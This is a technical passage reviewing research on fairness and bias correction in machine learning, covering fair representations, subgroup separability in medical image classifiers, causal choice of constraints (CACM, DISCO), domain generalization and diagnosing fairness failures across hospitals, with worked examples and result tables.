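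The parity gap is the difference between the groups in the share of people flagged. The odds gap is the larger of two such differences, one among sick people and one among healthy people. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of people with cancer and 10% of healthy people in both groups, a difference of 70 points. If the groups' cancer rates differ by 10 points, the two gaps must add up to at least 7 points. This classifier is exactly at that minimum, because it flags 31% of one group and 24% of the other and has no odds gap.

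Most of the fair representations trained on income and reoffending data fell well short of this limit, so they lost more predictive information than necessary. A simpler method came closer by using an ordinary model's scores with randomised thresholds set separately for each group, though this requires knowing each person's group when making a decision.

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of hiding on tabular data. They found that most well-known methods failed to remove the group information, and suspect that some reported benefits came from this failure. They therefore used Fair Normalizing Flows, which removed most of the group information. The table shows their results for predicting income in the Adult data and for a Dutch dataset. "Group recovery" is how well separate classifiers could predict the group from the representation, where a score of 0.5 is about as good as guessing.

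| Data and training | AUC | Group recovery | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult, hidden overall | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult, hidden within each label | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch, hidden overall | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch, hidden within each label | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

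Hiding the group overall nearly achieved demographic parity, but it reduced accuracy and widened the equalized odds gap on both datasets. Hiding it within each label did much less harm, but it did not always help. On a dataset of local crime rates, it widened the equalized odds gap from 0.20 to 0.28.

The class-conditional version also causes a problem in medicine when one group's patients tend to have more severe disease. Making the sick patients in both groups look alike then gives the same representation to patients with different severity, so a doctor could no longer read severity from the model's output in the same way for both groups.

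### How easily a model can recognise the group

A network can treat two groups differently only if it can tell them apart. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, call the ease of doing this subgroup separability. They start from the identity

P(y | x) = sum over a of P(y | x, a) · P(a | x).

The last factor is the chance that a person with input x belongs to group a. If the image reveals the group, this factor is close to 1 for the person's group and close to 0 for the other, and the model can learn a separate rule for each. If the image reveals nothing about the group, the factor is each group's share of the data, and the model applies the same weighted average of the two rules to everyone.

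Suppose an image has a 60% chance of showing disease, and a clinic labels group 0 correctly but records a quarter of group 1's positive cases as healthy. The chance of a positive label is then 60% in group 0 and 45% in group 1. A model that can distinguish the groups, and that flags anyone above 50%, will flag this image only in group 0. If it can't distinguish them and they are of equal size, it will predict 52.5% for both and flag the image in both, because group 0's correct labels raise the prediction for group 1 above the threshold.

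This protection fails if the clinic misses half of group 1's positive cases. The chance of a positive label in that group then falls to 30%, and the average falls to 45%. A model that can't tell the groups apart will miss the disease in both, and an audit comparing the groups' error rates would find no gap.

### The mislabeling experiment

The researchers measured separability by training classifiers to predict each group attribute from five sets of medical images. They then relabeled a random 25% of group 1's positive cases as negative and trained disease classifiers on the altered data. They tested these classifiers on unaltered labels and compared them with classifiers trained on the original data, using ten training runs for each.

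Depending on the attribute, group 1 is female patients, patients aged 60 or over, non-white patients or patients with darker skin. The last column, calculated from the disease rates, shows roughly what share of all group 1 images had the wrong label.

| Dataset and attribute | Image type | Separability (AUC) | Disease rate, group 0 / group 1 | Group 1 images mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, sex | Eye | 0.642 | 24% / 19% | 5% |
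| HAM10000, sex | Skin | 0.723 | 17% / 12% | 3% |
| HAM10000, age | Skin | 0.803 | 10% / 27% | 7% |
| PAPILA, age | Eye | 0.812 | 6% / 30% | 8% |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | Skin | 0.891 | 15% / 10% | 3% |
| CheXpert, age | Chest X-ray | 0.920 | 87% / 94% | 24% |
| MIMIC, age | Chest X-ray | 0.930 | 58% / 75% | 19% |
| CheXpert, race | Chest X-ray | 0.936 | 92% / 91% | 23% |
| MIMIC, race | Chest X-ray | 0.951 | 71% / 63% | 16% |
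| CheXpert, sex | Chest X-ray | 0.980 | 92% / 91% | 23% |
| MIMIC, sex | Chest X-ray | 0.986 | 71% / 67% | 17% |

Where separability was below 0.9, mislabeling caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy in either group. Above 0.9, accuracy for group 1 fell further as separability increased, while group 0 was mostly unaffected, except for sex in MIMIC, where accuracy for group 0 also fell significantly. The researchers suggest that the network had learned separate rules for men and women, so it had fewer examples to learn each rule from.

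They also froze each trained network and retrained its last layer to predict the group. Networks trained on the altered labels encoded more group information where the images contained more of it. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship of this kind. This gives some support to the assumption that ordinary training ignores irrelevant group information.

These results fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Every pairing above 0.9 comes from a chest X-ray dataset, and disease is much more common in those datasets than in the others. Mislabeling a quarter of positive cases therefore corrupted the labels of 16% to 24% of group 1's chest X-rays but only 3% to 8% of its other images. The X-ray models would probably have lost more accuracy even if separability made no difference. The datasets also differ greatly in size, from 420 images in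 PAPILA to 183,207 in MIMIC. A better test would vary separability within one dataset and keep everything else fixed.

Some later evidence comes from mammograms, where the subgroups included images from different scanner manufacturers. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) found that label bias changed the learned features mainly in the affected subgroup. The subgroups' results also changed depending on whether clean or biased labels were used to set the decision threshold. The size of this change depended on the affected subgroup's size and separability.

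Wrong labels can make groups easier for a model to distinguish. In Parikh and colleagues' face-outline experiment, described in the section on label errors, the maximum mean discrepancy between the network's internal representations of men and women rose from 0.10 with correct outlines to 0.29 when all the women's outlines were too small. The network learned to encode sex more strongly because sex helped to predict the faulty outlines. But forcing the representations to be alike did not narrow the accuracy gap.

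### Results for each kind of bias

The impossibility result does not settle whether hiding the group helps when a developer trains on biased data but wants accuracy on an unbiased target. Jones and colleagues tested this on the same eleven pairings. They altered half of group 1's positive cases in three ways, left group 0 unchanged, and tested every model on unaltered data.

| Disparity | Change to half of group 1's positive cases | Effect of hiding the group where separability was high |
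|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Made the images less sharp | Group 1 became more accurate |
| Prevalence | Removed them from the data | Little benefit |
| Annotation | Changed their labels to negative | Little benefit |

Where separability was low, hiding the group did not help under any of the three disparities and substantially reduced accuracy for both groups. Where hiding the group did help, the gains were a few percentage points at most, while some of the losses exceeded 20 points. The researchers suggest that when signs of the group are hard to find, they may be entangled with signs of disease, so the network loses both when the group is hidden.

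The success with presentation disparities may be partly due to how the researchers created them. A network can learn to ignore blur and still recognise the disease. If one group's scans show an earlier stage of disease, as in the ultrasound example, the network may have no such superficial difference to ignore.

The failure with prevalence disparities is less surprising for the adversary that hides the group overall, because equalized odds is the right constraint for an anti-causal task. But repeating the experiment with the class-conditional version produced the same pattern, so choosing the constraint that matches the causal graph was evidently not enough.

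One possible reason is that the researchers used a single value of λ for each method across all eleven pairings. A value suited to a large X-ray dataset may be far too high for 420 eye images.

Another limitation is that the unaltered data, used as the unbiased target, already had large differences in disease rates. In MIMIC, 75% of patients aged 60 or over had a disease label, compared with 58% of younger patients. Removing half of the older group's positive cases was meant to create a prevalence disparity, but it would have lowered that group's rate to about 60% and almost eliminated the existing disparity. The experiment is good evidence that hiding group membership can do serious harm, but it can't establish precisely which disparities make hiding it useful.

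### One representation for many tasks

Even if hiding the group rarely improves accuracy, it could still serve its original purpose of giving many teams data they can use fairly. Pouget and colleagues argue that most studies don't test this, because they train a representation using one task, such as predicting income, and then evaluate it on the same task. A representation that contained only a yes-or-no prediction of income could get a perfect score on such a test and still be useless for almost anything else.

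The TransFair benchmark uses US census data and hospital records, with four further tasks for each dataset, some closely related to the training task and others almost unrelated. Five existing methods for learning fair representations did reasonably well on the closely related tasks but got worse as the tasks became less related. On the hospital data, some supposedly fair representations led to larger demographic parity gaps than the original data did. A representation independent of the group could not produce any gap, so these methods must have left some group information in the representations.

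Training a representation to reconstruct the original data, rather than to predict a single label, made one method much better on unrelated tasks but worse on closely related ones. It helped two other methods less. The benchmark covers only tabular data and demographic parity, but its criticism of testing representations on the task they were trained for applies more widely.

A newer method addresses the problem of leftover group information. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the developer choose the largest acceptable parity gap and the required level of confidence. The method then:

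1. uses part of the data to train a representation;
2. trains a new adversary to predict the group from the finished representation;
3. measures on the remaining data how differently the adversary treats the two groups;
4. releases the representation only if the upper confidence limit on that difference is acceptable, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

Suppose the best possible adversary guesses "group 1" for 55% of group 1 and 48% of group 0. Then no yes-or-no classifier built on the representation can have a parity gap above 7 points, because that classifier would be a better adversary. On three datasets with two or three tasks each, six earlier methods either exceeded the chosen limit at least 10% of the time or made less accurate predictions.

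The guarantee holds only for the best possible adversary, which training can only approximate. It also covers only new data from the same population and, in its main version, only demographic parity. It may be useful to a developer who needs equal rates between groups across many tasks. But it does not ensure accurate predictions, and equal rates may be the wrong aim when one group really does have more disease.

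## Can one method cover every case?

Each correction in the earlier sections works under some causal graphs and fails under others. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single constraint works for every dataset, even when the data has only one unwanted attribute. A developer who is unsure of the graph therefore has no constraint that is safe to impose by default.

### Why no single constraint fits

Their theorem is about causal tasks, in which the core features affect the label Y. The table applies d-separation to the four types of attribute from the section on how bias arises.

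| Type of attribute A | Path from core features to A | Core features independent of A? | Independent of A given Y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the label | No open path | Yes | Yes |
| Causal (an effect of the label) | core → Y → A | No | Yes |
| Confounded with the label | core → Y ← common cause → A | Yes | No |
| Selected along with the label | core → Y → S ← A | No | Yes |

Neither constraint holds in every row. Some methods impose a third constraint, that Y be independent of A given the model's representation. Core features violate it when A is causal, because an arrow runs from Y to A, and when A is confounded, because a common cause links Y and A.

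The same model can require opposite constraints, as in the example of the website that predicts whether readers will find a review helpful. Readers marked 140 of its 200 detailed reviews and 60 of its 200 brief ones as helpful. A model that predicts "helpful" for every detailed review uses only the review's detail, which is a core feature. When the attribute A was the review's sentiment, which is confounded, this model satisfied demographic parity but violated equalized odds.

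Now let A be a badge that the website adds to 90% of the reviews marked helpful and, by mistake, to 10% of the others. The badge is an effect of the label. Of the 200 reviews with a badge, 132 are detailed, compared with 68 of the 200 without one, so the model predicts "helpful" for 66% of the reviews with a badge and 34% of the rest. It now violates demographic parity. It satisfies equalized odds, however, because 70% of helpful reviews and 30% of unhelpful ones are detailed, with or without a badge.

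The other half of the proof shows why the choice matters. If a model's output violates an independence that the core features satisfy, the model must be using something besides the core features, so its output depends on A. Kaur and colleagues then construct two distributions with the same relationship between the core features and the label Y, but different links between A and Y. The model's error differs between the two, so the model is not risk-invariant.

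Taken literally, the theorem has an exception. A model that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies both constraints in the table, and its error stays the same as long as the overall rate of Y does. The theorem is therefore about models that make useful predictions. Imposing both constraints at once doesn't solve the problem either, because for a yes-or-no label associated with A, the formula in the previous section implies that the output would have the same distribution in positive and negative cases.

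### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a fixed constraint, but it still allows a procedure that chooses the constraint based on the input graph.

Its scope also depends on the direction of causation between the label and the core features. Kaur and colleagues show in an appendix that in an anti-causal task, where the label Y causes the core features, those features are independent of the attribute A given Y for all four types of attribute. A developer who knows that the task is anti-causal and that the labels are correct can therefore use equalized odds without knowing the attribute's type.

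The four types do not cover wrong labels, which can make demographic parity the right constraint even in an anti-causal task, as in the skin clinic example.

When data come from several domains, such as different hospitals, the core features may vary between them, perhaps because one hospital sees more advanced disease. In that case, only constraints that also condition on the domain remain valid.

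### Choosing the constraint from the graph

Kaur and colleagues' own method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), is a procedure of the kind the theorem allows. It has two phases:

1. **Derive the constraints.** The user states each attribute's type, and CACM looks up the matching constraint. For other graphs, the user supplies the whole graph, and CACM searches for sets of recorded variables that d-separate the core features from each attribute.
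2. **Train with penalties.** CACM adds a penalty for each attribute to the usual training error. The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy between the model's outputs for different values of the attribute, calculated within the categories that the constraint conditions on.

In one test, the inputs were images of handwritten digits that varied in both colour and rotation. Colour depended on the label and rotation did not, so CACM minimised

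error + λ₁ · (difference between colours, given label and domain) + λ₂ · (difference between rotations).

Colour matched the label in 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. The researchers also made a quarter of the labels wrong at random, so a model that ignored colour could be at most 75% accurate. They ran similar tests on small NORB, a collection of photographs of toys with varying lighting and camera angles, and on Waterbirds, where the background depends on the type of bird. The table gives accuracy on the test domain, or worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds.

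| Data and what shifts | Ordinary training | Best of 14 rivals | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour | 30.9% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| Digits, rotation | 61.9% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Digits, both | 25.2% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Small NORB, lighting | 65.5% | 66.7% | 85.4% |
| Small NORB, camera angle | 78.6% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Small NORB, both | 64.0% | 64.2% | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds, background | 66.0% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
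| Waterbirds, background and weather | 37.0% | 64.7% | 70.5% |

CACM's advantage comes from attributes linked to the label. When only an independent attribute shifted, it did no better than the best other method. Its score for digits with both shifts is also less impressive than it looks in the comparison, since guessing between the two labels would score 50%.

CACM also had more information than its rivals in the digit and toy tests, where it alone received the colour or lighting of each training image. A comparison of constraints on small NORB gives a rough idea of how much this mattered:

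| Constraint on lighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Independent overall | 72.7% |
| Independent given domain | 76.2% |
| Independent given label | 79.7% |
| Independent given label and domain (correct) | 85.4% |

Even the worst of these constraints beat the best rival by 6 points, so the lighting records probably helped regardless of the constraint. Choosing the correct constraint added almost 13 more points. Its accuracy also stayed stable as the researchers strengthened the penalty, while the accuracy of a constraint that conditioned only on the domain eventually fell below 40%. When they set CACM to treat lighting as independent and camera angle as causal, the reverse of the truth, accuracy with both shifts fell from 69.6% to 65.1%, barely above ordinary training.

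The image experiments are stronger evidence for choosing a correct constraint than for switching between constraints. They included only causal and independent attributes, and conditioning on both label and domain is valid for either type. Confounded attributes, the reason a fixed constraint fails, appeared only in a small synthetic test. In that test, conditioning on the label improved results for the causal and selected attributes but worsened them for the confounded one, as the theorem predicts.

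Kaur and colleagues chose each method's settings using validation data that resembled the test domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that this is not a valid way to run a benchmark, because a developer facing an unknown domain has no such data. All the methods had the same advantage, but their scores may be higher than a developer could achieve. CACM also requires its user to record the attributes and state their types, and it cannot remove the influence of an unrecorded attribute.

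### One constraint for anti-causal tasks

Another way around the theorem is to restrict the task. Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026), in *DISCO*, consider only anti-causal tasks and argue that the type of bias then hardly matters. In their graph, a bias variable can be a common cause of the label and the input, can have a link to the label through selection, or can be a mediator, which is an effect of the label that in turn affects the input. They prove that a model relies only on the stable path from label to input if

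prediction ⊥ all bias variables | Y.

This is equalized odds applied to several attributes at once. The attributes can also be continuous, such as the angle of a light source.

The method enforces the criterion by penalising distance correlation, which measures dependence by comparing pairs of cases. If cases with similar attributes also tend to have similar predictions, the predictions and attributes are dependent. DISCO makes this comparison among cases with similar labels, and in theory the measure is zero only if the prediction and attributes are independent given the label. Calculating it directly for a batch of n cases requires storing n³ numbers, or about 17 million for 256 cases. Kavak and colleagues rearranged the calculation to store only about n² numbers, or 66,000.

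They trained models on six biased datasets and tested them on unbiased data. The first two rows show R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains, and the next three show accuracy averaged over the classes. The last row shows worst-group accuracy in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset and bias | Ordinary training | Best rival | Best DISCO version | Trained on unbiased data |
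|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, horizontal position | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Blobs, brightness of a second blob | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Face pose, direction of light | 61% | 71% | 80% | 98% |
| Labeled sex, skin tone | 74% | 85% | 86% | 90% |
| Waterbirds, background | 73% | 89% | 87% | 91% |
| Sentence pairs, negation words | 62% | 76% | 76% | – |

One of the two DISCO versions had the best score on five datasets, though three of the leads were small. The improvement over ordinary training was much clearer, and it appeared whether the bias came from a common cause, selection or a mediator. As with CACM, the researchers knew which variables caused the bias and, on most of the datasets, used unbiased validation data to choose the settings.

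As with balancing, the data must include some cases that break the usual pattern, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Some bias can also remain if a common cause isn't recorded. In a simulation with two bias variables, a model trained with a record of only one relied less on both, but still used them somewhat.

DISCO's users also have to decide which mediators count as bias. Kavak and colleagues suggest leaving a mediator out of the penalty if it carries useful, stable information about the label. Their proof treats the recorded label as the target, so it does not cover wrong labels like the skin clinic's.

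### The "no fair lunch" argument

Using CACM requires knowing the attribute types, and using DISCO requires knowing that the task is anti-causal. Jones and colleagues argue that, in general, a method can't work out the right assumptions from the training data, because for any dataset one could construct causal models that fit the data equally well but require different corrections. They call this argument "no fair lunch", after the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no algorithm is best for every possible problem.

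For example, the skin clinic's file records cancer in 140 of group 1's 700 patients. A method that uses only these counts to decide how many of the 700 to flag must choose the same number whether 140 patients have cancer or 210 do and the clinic mislabeled 70 of them.

| Patients flagged | Fewest possible errors if 140 have cancer | Fewest possible errors if 210 have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0 | 70 |
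| 175 | 35 | 35 |
| 210 | 70 | 0 |

A cautious compromise only spreads the errors across the two explanations.

The argument also applies to measures of fairness. Jones and colleagues suggest that when two measures conflict, each often assumes a different unbiased population. Demographic parity assumes one in which the groups should receive positive predictions equally often, while equalized odds uses the recorded labels as the standard. Even with a complete causal graph, somebody still has to decide which causal paths are fair, and therefore which population is the right one.

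Knowing the graph does not guarantee a working correction either. Jones and colleagues suggested that hiding group membership could be appropriate for unfair prevalence disparities, but it brought little benefit for them in the later experiments described in the previous section, which covered eleven pairings of dataset and attribute.

They accept a standard set of methods in fields where datasets share a causal structure and the sources of bias are clear, but they argue that medical imaging is too varied for this. Their argument is about what data alone can guarantee, so it doesn't show how often a wrong assumption does serious damage in practice. If most real shifts are mild, a developer might do well without any correction.

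### The case for ordinary training

Jones and Glocker note that methods for removing bias often do best on one benchmark but lose to ordinary training in a broader comparison. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made an influential comparison of this kind for domain generalization, where a model trains on several domains and makes predictions in a new one. They tested ordinary training against eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. They gave each method 20 random choices of settings and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They concluded that carefully tuned ordinary training performed as well as the best specialised methods.

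Ordinary training also beat earlier published results on four of the datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. Part of that lead may be because the study used a larger network than most earlier work on two of those datasets. The comparison within the study is more informative because all the methods used the same networks.

However, most of these datasets do not test the problem that the constraints are meant to solve. In six of the seven, the domain changes how the images look but probably has little effect on how they relate to their labels. For instance, sketches and photographs of dogs look different, but both are labeled "dog". A model trained in the ordinary way on such data has few misleading links to learn.

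Ordinary training does much worse when a correlation reverses. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports results for three domains named after their correlations: +90%, +80% and −90%. Ordinary training scored 67.8% and 69.1% on the first two but 21.1% on the last. Thirteen specialised methods did little better on the reversed domain, scoring between 20.3% and 27.6%, while the paper's own method reached 59.9%. Ordinary training may therefore match specialised methods in some comparisons because they all fail.

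Theory leads to a similar conclusion about when ordinary training is enough. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for a representation for which the same classifier is best in every training domain. If only the mix of inputs changes between domains, both methods approach the right model as the amount of data grows. If the inputs include effects of the label, or if there are confounders, ordinary training can stay biased even with unlimited data, while IRM can still find the right model under the paper's assumptions.

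### Using only the causes of the outcome

Another possible universal rule is to train a model only on causes of the outcome. The way causes produce an outcome should stay the same in a new place, even if other associations change. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this rule on 16 prediction tasks using tables of data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

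They used existing research to sort the features for each task. In the diabetes task, for example, they classed education and former smoking as causal. They classed obesity and diet as "arguably causal", since diabetes can also affect weight and eating habits. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as anti-causal, because diabetes makes them more likely. They then trained 42,000 models on different sets of features and tested them in familiar and new domains.

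Nastl and Hardt found that, allowing for statistical error, models trained on all the features were the most accurate in both the original domain and new domains on all 16 tasks. These models also often lost less accuracy when moved to a new domain. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had anti-causal features. In the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could test IRM and four other causal methods, none of them beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

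The strictest causal sets were sometimes tiny, with 5 of 7,491 features for predicting deaths in hospital. In seven tasks, models using the strictest sets mostly predicted the more common outcome for everyone. But the arguably causal sets were much larger, and models using them still did no better than models using all the features. The main result also held up in extensive checks for misclassified features, except in one task about students' answers, where removing the feature for the skill tested improved accuracy.

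This is strong evidence against using only causes by default, but weaker evidence against constraints such as equalized odds, because core features are not always causes. In an anti-causal task, such as diagnosing a disease from its symptoms, the core features are effects of the label, so a rule that keeps only causes discards the symptoms. Nastl and Hardt also judged models by accuracy, which does not show whether the errors fell more heavily on one group.

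### How large must a shift be?

Nastl and Hardt stress that their results do not contradict causal theory. According to the theory, a model based on all the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error when the other features can change without limit. Real datasets may omit some causes, and real changes may be mild.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, illustrate this with a simulation. A simplified version has one causal feature x, one non-causal feature r and the outcome

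y = x + s·r + noise,

where s is the strength of the link between r and y. In training, s is 1. Suppose x, r and the noise are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A model with both features learns to predict x + r, and a model with only the causal feature predicts x. Their average squared errors on new data are

(s − 1)² + 1 for the model with both features, and

s² + 1 for the model with only the causal feature.

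| Strength of the link in new data | Error with both features | Error with only the causal feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (gone) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

Leaving out r helps only if the link weakens by more than half. In the original simulation, the causal model was likewise the worse model when the link stayed the same and the better one when it reversed.

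Machlanski and colleagues looked at three of the tasks in which causal features had done worst. The relationship with the outcome changed a lot between domains for many of the features that Nastl and Hardt classed as causal, but was stable for many of the non-causal ones. Either the classification was wrong or unrecorded common causes were distorting the relationships. This explains why the causal models did badly, but the rule is still hard to use. If researchers who consulted the literature could not pick out stable causes from well-documented survey questions, most developers probably can't either.

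### Hidden confounders

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) argues that hidden confounders explain why ordinary training and extra features work so well. If an unrecorded variable affects both the inputs and the outcome, and its distribution differs between domains, P(X), P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) can all change. The recorded data may then contain no stable relationship for a method like IRM to find.

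In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with X within every domain. But the hidden confounder has a different average in each domain, so the outcome falls with X when all the data are pooled. A regression on X alone learns the wrong direction, and they saw similar behaviour in methods designed for new domains, including IRM. Adding averages and other summaries of X for each domain recovered the right direction. Adding a proxy for the confounder improved predictions further, even though the proxy did not cause the outcome.

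They prove that when a hidden confounder shifts in this way, predicting well requires learning relationships specific to each domain as well as invariant ones. Slides for a later version, *When Shifts Happen*, compare the three feature sets from Nastl and Hardt's study. A method based on decision trees scored 69.9% in new domains with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. A standard neural network scored 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. Most of the gain came from adding the arguably causal features, and adding the rest made little difference. IRM scored at most 64.9% with any set.

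The advice to learn separate relationships is harder to follow when the domains are groups of people, because the model can then exploit sensitive or biased information about a group. Equalized odds and demographic parity are meant to discourage this. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge the problem and limit their recommendation to domains that carry no sensitive information. Their approach might suit a model used with several kinds of scanner. If the domains were racial groups and one group's cancers were missing from the records, the model would learn a falsely low cancer rate for that group.

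## Can data show which kind of bias is present?

The skin clinic's file records cancer in 30% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. The counts alone fit at least three explanations: the true rates differ, the clinic recorded some cancers as healthy skin, or some cancer patients never entered the file. The photographs can sometimes help a developer choose among them.

Suppose again that a visual sign appears in 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless lesions. The table shows what group 1's file would contain under each explanation. It also includes a fourth explanation, in which the true rates differ and harmless lesions show the sign twice as often in group 1 as in group 0.

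| Explanation for group 1 | Recorded cancers with the sign | Recorded healthy with the sign | True chance of cancer, given the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates differ | 126 of 140 | 56 of 560 | 69% |
| Cancer patients are missing | 126 of 140 | 56 of 560 | 79% |
| A third of cancers have healthy labels | 126 of 140 | 112 of 560 | 79% |
| True rates differ, and harmless lesions look different | 126 of 140 | 112 of 560 | 53% |

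The first two explanations produce the same file. If the 140 recorded cancers are a random sample of group 1's cancers, their photographs look the same whether another 100 cancer patients are missing or never existed. In that case, neither the counts nor the photographs can show which explanation is correct, and the developer needs outside information, such as a registry's cancer rate.

Wrong labels do leave a trace. The 70 missed cancers are among the patients recorded as healthy, and 63 of them have the sign, which raises the share of recorded healthy patients with the sign from 10% to 20%. A developer who knows that group 0's labels are right can even estimate the number of missed cancers. If m is the share of group 1's recorded healthy patients who really have cancer, then

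10% + m · (90% − 10%) = 20%,

so m is 12.5%, or 70 of the 560 patients. With samples of this size, chance alone could move the estimate to anywhere between about 40 and 100.

But the fourth explanation produces exactly the same file as the third. The estimate works only if cancers look the same in both groups and harmless lesions do too. If they don't, the developer may change 70 correct labels and estimate a 79% chance of cancer for group 1's patients with the sign, when the real figure is 53%. The trace is also weaker if most of the cancers the clinic missed lacked the sign.

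A small audit could distinguish the third explanation from the fourth. Of the 112 patients in group 1 who have the sign but a healthy label, 63 have cancer under the third explanation and none do under the fourth, so re-examining a random ten of the 112 would almost certainly be enough.

Two newer diagnostic tools, the data bias profile and the audit of image outlines described in the section on label errors, have similar limits.

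### Measurement bias and historical bias

A similar problem arises when a developer knows that a difference between groups is unjust but not whether it is real. In historical bias, social conditions have changed the thing being measured, as when poor schooling lowers one group's skills. In measurement bias, the groups have the same skills, but a test understates them in one group. For labels, historical bias corresponds to an unfair prevalence disparity, and measurement bias to an annotation disparity.

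Baumann's thesis includes *Bias on Demand*, a 2023 study that generates synthetic data with chosen amounts of each bias. In simplified form, its equations for a label are

true score = merit − h · A + noise

recorded score = true score − m · A + noise,

where h is the amount of historical bias and m the amount of measurement bias. People with above-average scores get a positive label. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

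recorded score = merit − (h + m) · A + noise.

Only the sum of h and m affects the recorded labels, so a file with h = 1 and m = 0 can look the same as one with h = 0 and m = 1. *ProbLog4Fairness*, which bases its synthetic data on this model, notes that the two biases are mathematically equivalent for labels and treats them as one.

The study's experiments show why the kind of bias still matters. In one, a college admits students using test scores that are lower in one group. If the groups' skills really differ, leaving group membership out of the model's inputs has no effect, because the scores already reflect the difference accurately. But if skills are equal and the test understates them in the lower-scoring group, a model given group membership can learn that the same score indicates more skill in that group. Without that information, the model was less accurate and treated the groups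 unequally on every fairness measure in the study.

In another experiment, a simulated bank's records show women repaying loans less often than men. If the difference is real, perhaps because of unequal incomes, enforcing demographic parity makes the model less accurate. If the difference exists only because clerks give men more time before recording a late payment, either enforcing demographic parity or leaving gender out of the model removes the bias. Corrections that equalise error rates fail here because they treat the faulty records as correct. Demographic parity works partly because the simulated clerks' leniency shifts everyone's score by the same amount, whereas real clerks may be lenient with only some men.

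Selection can imitate historical bias too, as when a dataset includes mostly low-income members of one group.

*Bias on Demand* connects these choices to moral worldviews. On one view, "what you see is what you get", recorded differences between groups are real. On another, "we are all equal", the groups' real abilities are the same, so any recorded difference comes from faulty measurement. On a third, groups have equal potential, but unequal lives have produced real differences in ability. The same file can fit all three views, but a developer can settle some questions with further checks. For example, checking when clerks recorded payments as late could show whether they treated men and women differently. The developer still needs moral judgement to decide whether a real difference is unjust and what the model should do about it.

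### Comparing two places

Comparing data from two places can reveal more about which bias is present than data from one place alone. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) add a variable E to the causal graph, where E = 0 marks the training data and E = 1 marks data from the place where the model will be used. An arrow from E to a variable means that the variable's distribution differs between the two places even when its other causes have the same values.

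Their test looks for each of these arrows in turn:

1. Train a classifier to predict which place a case came from, using only the causes of the variable in question.
2. Use its predictions to weight the cases so that those causes have the same distribution in both places.
3. Test whether the variable's weighted average still differs.

They repeat this on many random samples of the data and combine the results. Images have too many pixels to compare one by one, so for images they instead test the output of a model trained to predict the diagnosis.

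Suppose 80% of patients are young at one hospital and 20% at another, and a disease affects 10% of young patients and 30% of older ones at both. The overall disease rates are 14% and 26%, but weighting the two age groups equally at each hospital makes both rates 20%. The test would therefore indicate an arrow from E to age but not from E to disease.

The researchers checked the test on dermatology data. When they compared random parts of the same dataset, it wrongly found a difference in 2% to 8.5% of cases, against an intended rate of 5%. When they removed younger acne patients from one copy of the data, it correctly found changes in age and diagnosis but not in the images.

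In another check, the researchers randomly shuffled the diagnoses in one copy, and the test detected changes in how common 19 of the 27 conditions were. It detected no change in the images given the diagnosis, which the researchers counted as correct because they had not altered the images. But after shuffling, images labeled as acne no longer mostly showed acne, so the distribution of images given the diagnosis had changed. The test may have missed this because it compares only averages. This matters for the clinic because a mismatch between images and labels is the main evidence of labeling errors.

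### Two failures in medicine

The first medical example was a model for recognising skin conditions. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on 12,024 cases from an American teledermatology service, then tested it on other cases from the same service and on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The table shows how often the correct condition was among the model's top three predictions.

| Age | United States | Colombia |
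|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% |

The largest gap between age groups grew from 1.05 percentage points to 12.86. Anyone who saw only the American results would reasonably have thought the model treated all ages alike. The gap was 21 points on 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand.

For the Colombian data, the test found arrows from E to every part of the graph. The patients were older than in the American data, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Among patients of the same age and sex, three conditions occurred at different rates in the two datasets. The images also differed between the datasets for patients of the same age and sex with the same condition. For example, older women with one common type of growth had a median of five photographs in Colombia and three in the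 United States.

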